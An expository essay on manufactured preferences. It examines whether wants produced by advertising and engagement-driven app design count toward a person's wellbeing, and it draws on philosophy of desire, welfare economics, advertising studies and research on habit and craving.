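# Manufactured preferences: when engineered desires should not count toward a person's good

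## What a person wants and what is good for them

A manufactured preference is one that someone else produced, deliberately or systematically, because they benefit when it is satisfied. Advertisers try to produce such preferences, and so do firms that earn more the longer people use their products. Many economists and philosophers hold that people do better when they get what they want. This view seems to imply that a company benefits people if it makes them want its product and then supplies it, however it created the want. The debate over manufactured preferences is about whether this implication is correct and, if it is not, which wants to leave out when judging how well someone's life is going.

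In an invented case, Ana installs a video app because a cook she likes posts one recipe a week on it. At first, she watches the recipe on Sunday and closes the app. A year later, she feels drawn to watch three hours a day, mostly videos unrelated to cooking. The company sells advertising, so it earns more when she watches more. Nobody forced Ana to watch or lied to her. She may enjoy the three hours or find them dull, and she may be content with the habit or wish it gone. The case leaves those facts open because theories of wellbeing disagree about which of them matter.

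### Desires, preferences and choices

Philosophers dispute what it is to desire, or want, something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that to desire something is to be disposed to act in whatever ways one believes are likely to bring it about. A rival theory identifies desire with a disposition to take pleasure in the thing. The two theories usually agree about what a person wants, but they could disagree about Ana. If she reaches for her phone every evening but gets no pleasure from the videos, she wants them according to the action theory but not according to the pleasure theory.

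People want some things for their own sake (intrinsic desires) and others only as a means (instrumental desires). Ana's first desire for the app was instrumental, since she wanted it for the recipe. Chris Heathwood's survey *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* shows why the difference matters to the view that wellbeing consists in getting what one wants. A woman wants snow in the mountains only because she plans to ski there. She has to cancel the trip, it snows anyway, and she gains nothing. Desire theorists therefore usually count only intrinsic desires. This is awkward in Ana's case, because they would ignore the desire that brought her to the app but count the one she developed there, if she now wants to keep watching for its own sake.

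A preference is a desire for one thing over another, as when Ana prefers watching another video to going to bed. A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from what someone chooses or does. The simplest rule for inferring one, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006) sets it out, counts X as at least as good as Y for a person if she picks X from some set of options that also contains Y. Economists add a consistency condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference. If she picks X when Y is available, she must not pick Y and leave X from any other set that contains both.

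Ana's choices break the condition. In her first month, she closed the app after the recipe when she could have kept watching. Now, with the same two options, she keeps watching. An analyst can call this inconsistency, or can split the record by date and find an earlier preference and a later one. The choices themselves don't show who or what produced the change.

### Why choice passes for evidence of benefit

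Early welfare economists such as A. C. Pigou thought that wellbeing consisted in states of consciousness, which Pigou proposed to measure indirectly, by using money to measure people's desires. Later economists, Heathwood reports, dropped the states of mind and took preference satisfaction to be wellbeing itself. On Pigou's view, a company that manipulates people's desires makes them a less reliable measure of wellbeing, but they can still be checked against the states of mind they were meant to measure. On the later view, there is no separate state of wellbeing to check them against, because satisfying the manufactured desires is itself wellbeing.

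Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, lists the premises that let standard welfare economics infer what benefits people from what they choose. Each of us is the best judge of our own wellbeing; coherent, stable preferences govern our judgments; and those preferences guide our choices, which we make in order to benefit ourselves. Suppose a policy leads a woman he calls Norma to eat a salad rather than a sandwich. To decide whether she is better off, the economist asks which she would choose, rather than debating what is good for her. If she would choose the salad, the economist concludes that she is better off with it. This approach is appealing because it replaces a contested question with a factual one and doesn't require anyone to tell Norma how to live.

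Chambers and Echenique (2025), in *Empirical welfare economics*, ask when an allocation of goods could count as efficient if we have data on people's past choices but cannot observe their utilities. A product team makes a similar inference when it treats engagement (clicks, viewing time, return visits) as a sign that users are getting something they value.

We cannot always infer what is good for people from what they prefer. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, think it obvious that people's preferences are not always self-interested, and that false beliefs can lead even self-interested people to prefer what is worse for them. Bernheim partly agrees. He separates direct judgments, about outcomes a person cares about for their own sake, from indirect judgments, about the means to those outcomes. Suppose Norma picks a yellow box because she misremembers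 it as holding bananas. It holds pears, and she would have preferred the apples in the red box. Her mistake lies in her indirect judgment about the boxes, not in her direct judgment about fruit. Bernheim thinks behavioural economics has only shown errors in indirect judgments. If someone knows the consequences and still prefers a thing, he holds, an analyst who disagrees has no objective ground for overruling her.

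If Ana expects the videos to leave her rested and they leave her feeling worse every time, her error is indirect, and Bernheim's approach can discount her choice. But the approach has no grounds for discounting it if she knows exactly what the three hours are like and prefers them to her old evenings. None of the standard premises is about where a preference came from. The requirement that preferences be stable comes closest, since Ana's preference changed within a year, but a preference that a company has instilled thoroughly enough will be stable.

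### Three theories of wellbeing

A person's wellbeing, or good, is how well their life goes for them. Philosophers usually sort theories of wellbeing into three families. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* stresses that these can agree on which things are good for people while disagreeing about what makes those things good.

According to hedonism, wellbeing consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain, and pleasure is good because it is pleasant. A hedonist would ask how Ana's three hours feel, count the tiredness next morning, and compare the total with the evenings she used to have. Jeremy Bentham, whose version is the simplest, measured pleasures by duration and intensity, so three hours of mild amusement might count for more than a very good half hour with a friend. For a hedonist, how much Ana wants the videos matters only because of the pleasure or frustration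 that wanting them causes.

Objective list theorists hold that certain things, commonly including knowledge and friendship, are good for people for reasons other than that people enjoy or want them. On such a theory, whether Ana's viewing is good for her depends on what the hours contain and what they crowd out. It may be a gain if she has become a good cook, but if she has stopped seeing her friends, that is a loss, and her eagerness to see the next video doesn't reduce it.

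Desire-satisfaction theory is the view that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. One reason to hold it comes from Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that would give you any experiences you liked for the rest of your life. Many people would refuse to plug in. A desire theorist can explain the refusal, because someone who wants to write a novel, for example, would get only the experience of writing one, and their desire would go unfulfilled.

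On the simplest desire theory, the videos are good for Ana. She strongly wants them and gets them at once, and most desire theorists agree that the stronger the desire, the greater the benefit of satisfying it. If a life's value is the sum of such satisfactions, a company could improve almost anyone's life by creating strong desires and satisfying them. Derek Parfit devised an example to show how odd this is. He offers to inject you with an addictive drug. Every morning from then on, you will have an extremely strong desire for another injection, and he will always supply it. The drug gives no pleasure, but going without it hurts. Parfit thought that few people would accept, yet the summing theory implies that accepting would make their lives better. Desire theorists have responded with versions that count only some desires, such as those a person wants to have or would have if she knew all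 the facts.

The origin of a want is a problem chiefly for desire theories, because only on those theories does wanting a thing make it good for a person. For a hedonist, a pleasure that marketing brought about is as good as any other equally pleasant one. For an objective list theorist, friendship is good for Ana even if a telephone company's slogan prompted her to seek it. But on a desire theory, whoever produces Ana's wants helps decide what is good for her, and can choose something cheap to supply. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith even argued that satisfying wants produced in this way adds nothing to a person's good.

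Manufactured wants also cause some trouble for the other families of theories. Some philosophers define pleasure as experience that the subject wants to continue, and on that definition a manufactured want can be part of what makes an experience a pleasure. If an objective list includes autonomy, having one's wants shaped from outside could itself be a loss. Hybrid theories, on which a good such as knowledge benefits people only if they also enjoy it or want it, partly share the desire theorist's problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a more general objection, which it traces to Aristotle: people want to write a great novel because they think it worth writing, so a theory that derives the worth from the wanting has the explanation backwards. Anyone who accepts this objection will regard the problem of manufactured wants as one of several symptoms of that mistake.

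### Four kinds of influence

An outside party can get Ana to watch more in at least four ways, and her viewing figures might look the same after each.

It can inform her choice. Richard Jeffrey's model of preference change, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, makes this precise. Each complete way the world might be, *w*, has a value for the person, *u(w)*. The value of an option X, written *U(X)*, is the average of *u* over the worlds in which X is true, weighted by how probable she thinks they are. When she learns that A is true, the value of X becomes *U(A ∩ X)*, the weighted average over the worlds in which both A and X are true, but the underlying values *u* don't change. Suppose Ana would value an evening with the app at 10 if the recipes are good and at 2 if they are bad, thinks the two equally likely, and values an evening without it at 7. An evening with the app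 is then worth 6 to her, so she doesn't install it. When a friend tells her that the recipes are good, that value rises to 10, her preference reverses and she installs the app, although her tastes haven't changed.

A change of taste alters the underlying values. The value Ana puts on an evening without the app might fall from 7 to 3, though she has learned nothing new about such evenings. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that economists need not assume such changes, because stable preferences and changes in information (more precisely, in prices and income) could explain addiction, habit, fashion and the effects of marketing. Economists largely stopped discussing preference change as a result. If Stigler and Becker were right, nobody manufactures tastes, and the worry about Ana is about what she knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two reasons to doubt that their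 explanation covers all these cases. Belief-based models work only under fairly strong constraints, and it is hard to make sense of refining a taste, or of restraining oneself, if tastes never really change. The doubt seems well placed, since someone who has come to like olives has done more than learn a fact about them.

An outside party can also trigger an impulse without changing a person's tastes. Bernheim and Rangel (2002), in *Addiction, Cognition, and the Visceral Brain*, propose that cues in an addict's surroundings affect behaviour by changing how the brain characterises the decision, while leaving the underlying preferences unchanged. Their 2004 paper, *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, adds that addicts' use is frequently a mistake, that experience sensitises people to the cues, and that addicts understand this about themselves and try to manage it. *A Foundation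 for Cue-Triggered Behavior* extends the idea beyond drugs to social and risky decisions, and suggests that advertisers could use it. It describes the effect as sudden "preference reversals", so the dispute over whether cues change preferences is partly about words. Whether a notification sound works on Ana in this way is an empirical question that a model of drug addiction cannot settle, but if it does, her tapping the notification is poor evidence that she prefers the videos to sleep.

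Finally, someone can change what a person chooses by removing alternatives, without changing how she ranks the options. Say the company buys the website where Ana used to find recipes and shuts it down. She turns to the app because it is the best option left, but she would go back to the website if it reopened.

Of the four, only a change of taste manufactures a preference outright, and then only when whoever brings it about does so because satisfying the new taste serves them. A father who teaches his daughter to like vegetables for her own benefit has changed her taste but has not manufactured a preference. A person who is given information, or told a lie, still chooses by her own values. A desire theorist can deal with the lie by asking what she would want if she knew the truth, without asking who shaped her tastes. Triggers and lost alternatives are harder to classify, because either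 can lead to a new taste in time. After months of answering notifications, Ana might develop a settled liking for what she finds. People who cannot get what they want sometimes come to want what they can get, which philosophers call an adaptive preference. When a firm profits from such a process and keeps it running, the resulting taste counts as manufactured too. The definition includes the word "systematically" to cover these cases, since nobody at the company need have decided that Ana should want three hours of video a day.

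### Wrong, unfree, or bad for her

People who object to what happened to Ana may mean that the company wronged her, that she no longer watches freely, or that watching does her no good. These complaints often arise together, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for the others.

A desire produced by manipulation can still lead to something good for the person who has it. Suppose a gym frightens Ana into running with invented health statistics, and she grows to love it and runs happily for thirty years. The gym wronged her, but by most theories the running is still good for her. An act of self-sacrifice, on the usual definition that Heathwood discusses, is voluntary, well informed and against the agent's own interest. If such acts are possible, even a fully free choice can be bad for the person who makes it.

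Deciding whether something is good for a person also does not settle what anyone may do about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone could hold a highly demanding view of what makes a life go well and also a strict liberal view that forbids all paternalistic interference. Even if the three hours are worth nothing to Ana, it does not follow that a regulator should limit them or that the company did anything it should apologise for.

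From here on, the subject is benefit, meaning whether getting the thing is good for the person who has come to want it. This involves two comparisons. Now that Ana wants the videos, she may be better off tonight with them, since going without would leave her restless. Whether she is better off than if she had never acquired the want is a separate question. Parfit's addict is also better off each morning with the injection than without it, but that gave him no reason to accept the first injection.

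## How advertising changes what people want

Adverts change what people buy. The textbook model of competition can't explain this, because it assumes that people have fixed preferences and already know every price and quality. *The Economic Analysis of Advertising* (Bagwell 2003) sets out three explanations that economists have offered: adverts change people's tastes, inform them, or make the product itself more enjoyable. Suppose Ana sees a run of perfume adverts and then pays £25 for a bottle. Whether her purchase is evidence that the perfume is good for her depends on which explanation is right.

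### Persuasion, information and enjoyment

The persuasive account, on which advertising changes people's tastes, dominated economic writing in the first half of the twentieth century. Joan Robinson wrote of the customer in 1933 that an advertisement "plays upon his mind with studied skill". A simple model in Bagwell's survey multiplies the most each person would pay by a factor that grows with advertising. If Ana would have paid at most £20 and the factor is 1.5, she will now pay up to £30, and she buys at £25 only because of the adverts. The economist Dorothea Braithwaite argued in 1928 that we should measure the effect on buyers by the tastes they had beforehand. By those tastes, Ana has lost £5, because she paid £25 for something worth £20 to her, whereas by her present tastes she has gained £5. Her purchase is good evidence of what she wants now, but not of which tastes we should use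 to measure her benefit.

If adverts inform people, what they buy is much better evidence of what is good for them. Chicago economists developed this account in the 1960s, starting from the fact that it takes people time to find out what is for sale, where and at what price. An advert that shortens the search helps them get what they already wanted. But some adverts, such as those for perfume, contain hardly any facts. Phillip Nelson argued in the 1970s that even these inform buyers indirectly. He reasoned that efficient firms gain most from extra customers, so heavy advertising suggests a good deal. Firms also aim their adverts at the people most likely to value the product, and reminders are most profitable for firms whose customers were satisfied last time. Nelson thought adverts would help buyers in these ways even if the buyers never worked out the reasoning. Nicholas Kaldor pointed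 out that the information comes from an interested party. Richard Schmalensee added that low-quality goods may be cheaper to make, in which case their makers could gain more from each extra sale and have more reason to advertise.

The third account comes mainly from Becker and Murphy's *A Simple Theory of Advertising as a Good or Bad* (1993). They treat an advert and the advertised product as complements, like bread and butter. A person's satisfaction depends on the amount of advertising *A*, the amount of the product *X* and everything else *Y*, and more *A* raises the extra satisfaction from another unit of *X*. Ana's preferences over these combinations never change. The adverts have given the perfume some glamour, and she enjoys wearing a glamorous perfume more than a plain one. On this account, her purchase shows that the perfume, glamour included, is worth at least £25 to her. It doesn't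 show that the advertising as a whole benefits her, because she may dislike the adverts themselves. Becker and Murphy allow for this with the example of television viewers, who put up with commercials they dislike in exchange for the programmes. Bagwell notes that a person who objects to an advert on a passing bus gets no such compensation.

Chicago Booth's *Accounting for Tastes* quotes Becker's complaint that economists had thought preferences "either too stable or too easily manipulated". His own approach has a weak point, visible in the version he had published with George Stigler in 1977. In that version, advertising makes a household believe, "correctly or incorrectly", that it gets more out of the product. If the belief is incorrect and the household gets no extra enjoyment, the supposed benefit rests on a mistake, and most theories of wellbeing would discount it.

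Economists cannot tell from sales figures whether advertising persuades people to buy a product or adds to their enjoyment of it. Dubois, Griffith and O'Connell (2016), in *The effects of banning advertising in junk food markets*, estimated how television adverts affect purchases of crisps in Britain. Their model lets adverts alter how much shoppers value a brand, how much they mind its price and how much they care about its healthiness, and it can predict purchases without assuming why adverts have these effects. To judge whether a ban would benefit shoppers, the economists had to choose between the two explanations. If adverts persuade, shoppers choose using valuations that advertising has altered, but how much they benefit depends on their valuations with that effect removed, so a ban stops them choosing badly. If advertising is part of the product, a ban takes away something they valued.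 Any price changes affect shoppers' welfare in the same way under both explanations.

### Counting by old tastes or new ones

In *Advertising and Welfare*, Dixit and Norman (1978) accepted that adverts change tastes and asked whether firms advertise too much. They compared the outcomes with and without the adverts, judging both first by the tastes people had before the adverts and then by the tastes they had afterwards.

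In an invented example, Ben buys candles from the only seller in town, who makes them for £2 each. Each month a first candle is worth £9 to him, a second £7 and a third £4. The seller makes the most profit by charging £7, and Ben buys two. Then the seller spends £5 per customer on adverts, which raise each of Ben's valuations by £5, to £14, £12 and £9. The most profitable price is now £9, and Ben buys three. The seller's profit on candles rises from £10 to £21, a gain of £6 after paying for the adverts.

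| Tastes used to value the candles | Ben's surplus before | Ben's surplus after | Change for Ben | Change for the seller | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-advert tastes throughout | £2 | −£7 | −£9 | +£6 | −£3 |
| Post-advert tastes throughout | £12 | £8 | −£4 | +£6 | +£2 |
| Whichever tastes Ben has at the time | £2 | £8 | +£6 | +£6 | +£12 |

Ben's surplus is what the candles are worth to him minus what he pays. He buys the same candles at the same prices in every row. In the first two rows, the higher price moves money from Ben to the seller, so it cancels out of the total. The total is then the value of the third candle (£4 by his old tastes or £9 by his new ones) minus the £2 it costs to make and the £5 for the adverts.

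If the adverts had cost £8, the seller would still have gained £3, but Ben and the seller together would have lost £6 judged by Ben's old tastes and £1 judged by his new ones. So a profitable campaign can leave buyer and seller worse off overall, even judged by the tastes it produced. Dixit and Norman proved more generally that when a small increase in advertising raises the price, the change in total welfare is approximately the change in profit minus the price rise multiplied by the number of units people were already buying. Say a firm sells 1,000 units, and a little more advertising lets it charge 1p more and adds £6 to its profit. Existing buyers pay £10 more, so welfare falls by about £4. The choice of tastes barely matters, because it affects only the value of the few extra units. Since a firm advertises until the last pound adds nothing to its profit, that pound lowers welfare whenever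 it raises the price.

Economists objected to Dixit and Norman's result on several grounds. It assumes that advertising raises prices, but Bagwell finds the evidence for this mixed. Crisps seem to fit the assumption, since Dubois and his co-authors predict that average prices would fall by 4% after a ban. Carl Shapiro (1980), in a comment also titled *Advertising and Welfare*, showed that the result need not hold when there is more than one consumer. Before the campaign, the candles go to the people whose old tastes favoured them. Some of those candles would have been worth more to somebody else by post-advert tastes, so adverts that redirect them produce a gain that Dixit and Norman left out.

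Franklin Fisher and John McGowan raised a more basic objection, which leads to the table's third row. The two candles Ben was already buying were worth £16 to him and are now worth £26, and Dixit and Norman ignore this extra £10. If the adverts make candlelit evenings more enjoyable for him, leaving it out seems wrong. But if they have only made him want candles more, counting it implies that a company benefits people by strengthening their desire for things they already have. The same implication made Parfit's addiction case awkward for desire theorists. The £10 looks like a real gain only if Ben gets more out of the candles, and we can't tell that from his willingness to pay.

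### How an advert can produce a liking

Psychologists have studied several ways in which a person can come to like something without learning anything favourable about it. The simplest is repeated exposure. People recognise a name or logo a little more easily each time they see it, and on the usual explanation they take this ease as a sign that the thing is likeable. In *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, Robert Zajonc (1968) showed people nonsense words, invented characters resembling Chinese writing, and photographs of strangers, some of them as many as 25 times. People gave more favourable ratings to what they had seen more often. A firm that repeats its name for years may get the same effect, but repetition doesn't prove persuasion, because on Nelson's view it reminds customers of products they had good reason to like.

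Adverts also pair brands with things people already like. Dubois and his co-authors reproduce one advert of the model Elle Macpherson eating Walkers crisps and another of the former footballer Gary Lineker with the FA Cup full of them. Neither picture is evidence about the crisps, but a viewer who enjoys looking at the celebrity and often sees the brand beside them may later feel some of that warmth towards the packet alone. Psychologists call this evaluative conditioning, a change in how much someone likes one thing because it has appeared with another.

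Wilhelm Hofmann and colleagues (2010), in *Evaluative Conditioning in Humans*, pooled the results of many such experiments and found an average effect of about half a standard deviation. That is moderate for psychology, though it comes largely from laboratory ratings, which have no consequences for the participant. The effect was larger among participants who had noticed which things were paired. This is evidence against the popular idea that advertisers work mainly beneath awareness. Someone can know that a firm paid Lineker to hold the crisps and still like the brand more.

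Advertising that works through social comparison may change how a viewer feels about being without a product, without changing how much she likes it. She sees admired people who own it, compares herself with them, and feels a lack she didn't feel before. Buying the product removes that feeling, but if it does nothing else, she is back where she started, minus the price. She might also gain some social standing, which, under the complement account, would be part of what she bought. In Stigler and Becker's model, jewellers and fashion houses compete in a single market for prestige. But standing is partly relative, so if her neighbours respond to the same campaign, they all pay and none of them gains standing over the others.

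### What brands do to tasting and buying

Samuel McClure and colleagues (2004), in *Neural Correlates of Behavioral Preference for Culturally Familiar Drinks*, gave Coke and Pepsi to 67 people. In blind tastings, the participants as a group split about evenly between the two. In another test, the researchers labelled one cup as Coke and told participants that an unlabelled cup might hold either drink, though both held Coke. Participants strongly favoured the labelled cup. The same test with Pepsi produced no comparable effect. Brain scans also showed that seeing a Coke can before a sip changed activity in regions associated with memory and with control of behaviour, but seeing a Pepsi can did not.

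In *Effects of Fast Food Branding on Young Children's Taste Preferences* (2007), Thomas Robinson and colleagues ran a similar test on 63 children aged three to five. Each child tasted pairs of identical foods and drinks, one in McDonald's packaging and one in plain, and said which tasted better or that both tasted the same. For chips, 77% chose the McDonald's portion and 13% the plain one. For carrots, which had no obvious connection with the restaurant, the figures were 54% and 23%. The hamburger results were unclear. Children with more television sets at home, and those who ate at McDonald's more often, favoured the branded food more, but families with many televisions may differ in many other ways.

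These results are the best support for the complement account, because a drink that tastes better with its label showing is a better drink for the drinker. The children's answers are more relevant than the adults' choices because the researchers asked the children about taste. But a four-year-old who points at the familiar wrapper may be reporting what she tasted or just choosing the wrapper. Neither experiment showed participants any adverts. They already had years of experience with the brands, and adverts were only part of that experience.

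Brand preferences can last a long time. Market shares for the same packaged goods differ widely between regions, and *The Evolution of Brand Preferences* (Bronnenberg, Dube and Gentzkow, 2012) used people's purchases and records of where they had lived to measure how much of the difference comes from buyers' preferences. A person who moves faces the same shelves, prices and current adverts as her new neighbours, so if she keeps buying differently from them, the likely reason is something in her past. The study found that brand preferences are highly persistent and explain 40% of the geographic variation in market shares. If a coffee brand had half the market in one region and a fifth in another, this average would attribute 12 of the 30 percentage points to buyers' preferences and 18 to what shops and firms are doing now.

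The movers' preferences came from their earlier surroundings, which included the brands their parents cooked with and the local shop stocked, as well as old adverts. Someone may be loyal to the coffee they grew up with without anyone having engineered that loyalty. Bronnenberg and colleagues also conclude that brand preferences create large barriers for new competitors, which gives firms a reason to try to create such loyalties early.

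### How much adverts sell

The effect of adverts on sales is hard to measure because firms advertise where and when they expect people to buy anyway. Sun cream adverts and sun cream sales both rise in summer, for example. Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman (2021), in *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability*, addressed this problem using sales of 288 established brands of American packaged goods in 12,671 stores from 2010 to 2014. Firms buy most television slots in bulk long in advance, then fill gaps with whatever slots stations have left, so they can't fully control how many adverts each city sees in a given week. The economists used this partly accidental variation to estimate how adverts affected sales, after allowing for lasting differences between stores, for seasons and for national trends. As a check, they compared stores on either side of the borders between television markets and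 got almost the same results.

The study reports an elasticity for each brand, which is the percentage change in sales, now and over the following year, when the firm advertises 1% more. The median was 0.014, so a typical brand that advertised 10% more would sell about 0.14% more. Two thirds of the estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Earlier reviews of published studies had put the average above 0.15, perhaps because researchers and journals preferred striking results. Randomised experiments on 141 brands in the 1980s, which probably escaped that bias, had found an elasticity of 0.05 for established products.

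Most of this advertising lost money. Assuming manufacturers keep 30% of the retail price as profit on each unit, the median brand got back about 12 cents for each dollar it spent on a week's adverts. Even when Shapiro and colleagues compared each brand's whole advertising schedule with no advertising, only about a third of brands made a profit on it. They suggest that some managers overestimate what adverts do, and that others advertise to protect their careers. These losses undermine a common argument that adverts must shape people's desires because firms wouldn't otherwise pay for them. They also count against Galbraith's picture of passive consumers, at least for familiar products such as soup and detergent.

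The study is weaker evidence about products that people don't yet know. Bagwell describes a model in which a firm sends *A* adverts at random to *N* people, and the share who see at least one is approximately 1 − e^(−A/N). An average of one advert per person reaches 63% of them, two reach 86% and three reach 95%. By the time a brand is among the country's best sellers, almost everyone has heard of it, so further adverts inform few people, though the early ones may have had a large effect.

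The estimates also exclude tastes that took decades to form. To isolate the effect of advertising, the economists had to set aside all lasting differences between stores' customers, including the regional loyalties that the migration study found. The two studies are therefore compatible. An extra week of adverts can have almost no effect on people who have preferred a brand since childhood, whether or not earlier advertising helped form that preference.

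Brand-by-brand figures also don't measure the combined effect of all the advertising in a market. In the British crisp study, if Walkers alone had stopped advertising its main brand for a month, that brand's sales would have fallen by 1.6% and total crisp sales by 0.4%. If every firm had stopped for long enough that the effects of past adverts wore off, total sales would have fallen by 15% at unchanged prices, or by 10% once firms cut their prices in response. Dubois and colleagues simulated this market-wide halt rather than observing one, so the larger figures depend on their model holding in a market without adverts. They also predict that two thirds of the lost crisp purchases would go to other junk food such as chocolate and cakes. If these figures are right, crisp adverts influence which snacks people want much more than they create a desire for snacks.

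Sales are an indirect measure of taste. In the same study, supermarket shoppers with median exposure to adverts would pay 7 pence less for a slightly healthier packet of crisps than shoppers who had seen none. That is a change in what shoppers care about, or in what they believe about crisps, and it might not show up in the number of packets sold. Sales can also rise without any change in taste. A shopper who learns from an advert that her usual brand is half price this week may buy three packets instead of one, although she likes it no more than before.

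## How product design produces compulsive use

The company behind Ana's video app has her attention for as long as she uses it, whereas a television advert has thirty seconds with someone who is waiting for something else. The company also records what she does and can change the app overnight. It profits from her desire to keep using the app. Some of that use may become compulsive, meaning that she continues, or finds it hard to stop, even when she intends to stop or no longer enjoys it.

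### What each feature does to the user

Most of the videos in Ana's feed bore her slightly, a few delight her, and she can't tell which kind is next. A reinforcement schedule is the rule that determines when an action earns a reward. In *Schedules of Reinforcement* (1957), C. B. Ferster and B. F. Skinner trained pigeons to peck a disc for grain. When the grain came after a fixed number of pecks, the birds paused after each reward. When the number varied unpredictably around an average, they pecked fast and hardly paused at all. Slot machines pay out on this second kind of schedule.

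Unpredictable rewards make it hard to stop scrolling. Suppose each swipe has an independent 1 in 10 chance of bringing up a video Ana loves. She will need ten more swipes on average to reach the next one, whether she has just watched a good video or nine dull ones. If one more swipe seemed worthwhile a minute ago, it seems equally worthwhile now. If every tenth video were good, she could watch it and leave, knowing that nine dull ones came next. Unpredictable rewards also make a behaviour slow to fade once the rewards stop, because a long dull stretch looks like others that ended well. Any feed of mixed quality has this unpredictability, even if nobody designed it that way.

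Infinite scroll and autoplay remove the points at which a person would otherwise decide whether to continue. When a page ends or a video stops, the user has to act to see more, whereas autoplay keeps going until the user acts to stop it. Amar Cheema and Dilip Soman (2008), in *The Effect of Partitions on Controlling Consumption*, found that people ate or gambled less when the same total was divided into separate packages, which suggests that even small interruptions can reduce consumption. Brennan Schaffner and colleagues (2025) tested autoplay in an experiment with 76 American Netflix users. Those who switched it off watched less per day and had shorter sessions. They had the same films and series available as before, so part of their earlier viewing had depended on the default.

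Notifications reach Ana when she isn't using the app. They are cues of the kind Bernheim and Rangel described, and they can prompt her to open the app without changing how much she values the videos. But they may account for less use than people suppose. In *Why are smartphones disruptive?*, Maxi Heitmayer and Saadi Lahlou (2021) had people wear small cameras through the day and found that they began 89% of their phone interactions without a notification prompting them.

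A streak, or count of consecutive days of use, gives people a reason to open an app regardless of what they will find there. Snapchat counts the consecutive days on which two friends have sent each other a picture or video, and the count returns to zero if either of them misses a day. The hundredth day's message may be no more interesting than the second's, but skipping it would end a 99-day streak for both friends. *On or Off Track* (Jackie Silverman and Alixandra Barasch, 2023) found that people were less likely to continue an activity when a record showed them a broken streak than when it showed an unbroken one.

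Visible like counts reward people for posting and influence what others like. In *The Power of the Like in Adolescence*, Lauren Sherman and colleagues (2016) showed 32 teenagers photographs, including some of their own, with made-up like counts. The teenagers were more likely to like a photograph that already seemed popular. When their own photographs had many likes, brain scans showed more activity in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward. Björn Lindström and colleagues (2021) analysed more than a million posts and found that people tended to post again sooner when they had been receiving likes at a higher rate, much as animals adjust their effort to the rate at which they receive food. The researchers found the same pattern in a follow-up experiment in which they controlled the likes.

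Personalised ranking strengthens several of these effects. The system predicts how Ana will respond to each available video and puts the most promising ones first. If this raises her chance of a good video from 1 in 10 to 1 in 4, her average wait falls from ten swipes to four. This may benefit her, since she finds more of what she enjoys, but that depends on what the system predicts. Qazinform's *TikTok faces EU scrutiny over harmful ‘rabbit hole’ recommendations* reports a preliminary finding by the European Commission that TikTok's ranking prioritises viewing time over users' explicit requests to see less of something. If so, a person who can't look away from dieting videos would keep getting them even after asking for fewer.

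### Habits that outlast enjoyment

A habit is a learned link between a situation and an action, strong enough for the situation to trigger the action without a decision. In *How are habits formed*, Phillippa Lally and colleagues (2010) asked 96 volunteers to repeat a new behaviour every day in the same setting, such as drinking a glass of water after breakfast. The behaviour became more automatic quickly at first and then levelled off. The median volunteer took 66 days to nearly reach that plateau, with individual estimates from 18 to 254 days. Ana's year with the app is long enough for most people to form a habit, and the cues for using a phone app (a queue, a sofa, a dull moment) occur many times a day, giving the habit more chances to form than a once-daily glass of water.

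People may keep up a habit after its reward has gone. In *The Pull of the Past* (2011), David Neal, Wendy Wood and colleagues gave cinema-goers either fresh or week-old popcorn. People who seldom ate popcorn at the cinema left most of the stale popcorn. Those who usually ate it there ate about as much stale popcorn as fresh, though they said they disliked the stale popcorn. They ate less of it in a meeting room, or when they had to use their non-dominant hand. Someone who inferred their preferences from how much they ate in the cinema would have concluded that they didn't mind whether popcorn was stale.

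### Wanting without liking

Habitual use can be almost absent-minded, but some people think about an app all day and strain to get back to it. In the best-known research on craving, the neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson distinguish wanting, the pull toward a reward, from liking, the pleasure of getting it.

Researchers can measure how much a rat likes a taste by watching its face. Rats, like newborn babies, lick their lips at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one. In 1989 Berridge, Isabel Venier and Robinson destroyed nearly all of the dopamine supply to the reward regions of rats' brains. Many people had thought this chemical messenger was the source of pleasure. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without tube feeding, but they still licked their lips as normal rats do when sugar solution reached their mouths. They liked food as much as before even though they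 no longer wanted it.

Later experiments raised dopamine instead. Susana Peciña and colleagues (2003) used mutant mice with unusually high dopamine levels. These mice ran to a sweet reward more directly than normal mice and paused less on the way, but their faces showed no extra pleasure when they got there. Cindy Wyvell and Berridge (2000) trained rats to press a lever for sugar and also taught them that a certain cue meant sugar was coming. In the final test, no sugar came, but rats given amphetamine in the nucleus accumbens, where it releases dopamine, pressed much more than usual while the cue was on. In a separate taste test, the amphetamine didn't make sugar any more pleasant to them.

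Robinson and Berridge proposed in 1993 that repeated drug use makes this dopamine system lastingly oversensitive to the drug and its cues. A person could then crave the drug more each year while enjoying it the same amount or less. Evidence from people with Parkinson's disease suggests that the system can drive other behaviour too. Some take dopamine agonists, drugs that imitate dopamine. Daniel Weintraub and colleagues (2010) studied 3,090 patients and found problem gambling, compulsive buying or similar disorders in 17.1% of those on the agonists and 6.9% of the others.

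Gambling shows that wanting and liking can separate without a drug. Luke Clark and colleagues (2009) had volunteers play a simplified slot machine. When the reels stopped one place short of a win, players found the result less pleasant than an ordinary loss. But if they had chosen the winning symbol themselves, the near-miss increased their desire to keep playing more than an ordinary loss did.

There is less evidence on apps. Niklas Ihssen and Michael Wadsley (2021) asked social media users separately how much they wanted to use the sites and how much they enjoyed using them. Wanting predicted how often people checked and how many problems their use caused, but liking did not. Robinson and Berridge's theory predicts this pattern, but a survey can't show whether the apps produced the wanting. Drugs also act directly on the dopamine system, whereas videos act through the senses, as food does.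 Nobody has shown that scrolling causes the lasting changes that drugs cause in rats. The animal experiments do show that the brain can produce strong pursuit without matching pleasure. Ana's three hours are therefore weak evidence that she enjoys them, and her eagerness to start is only slightly better evidence.

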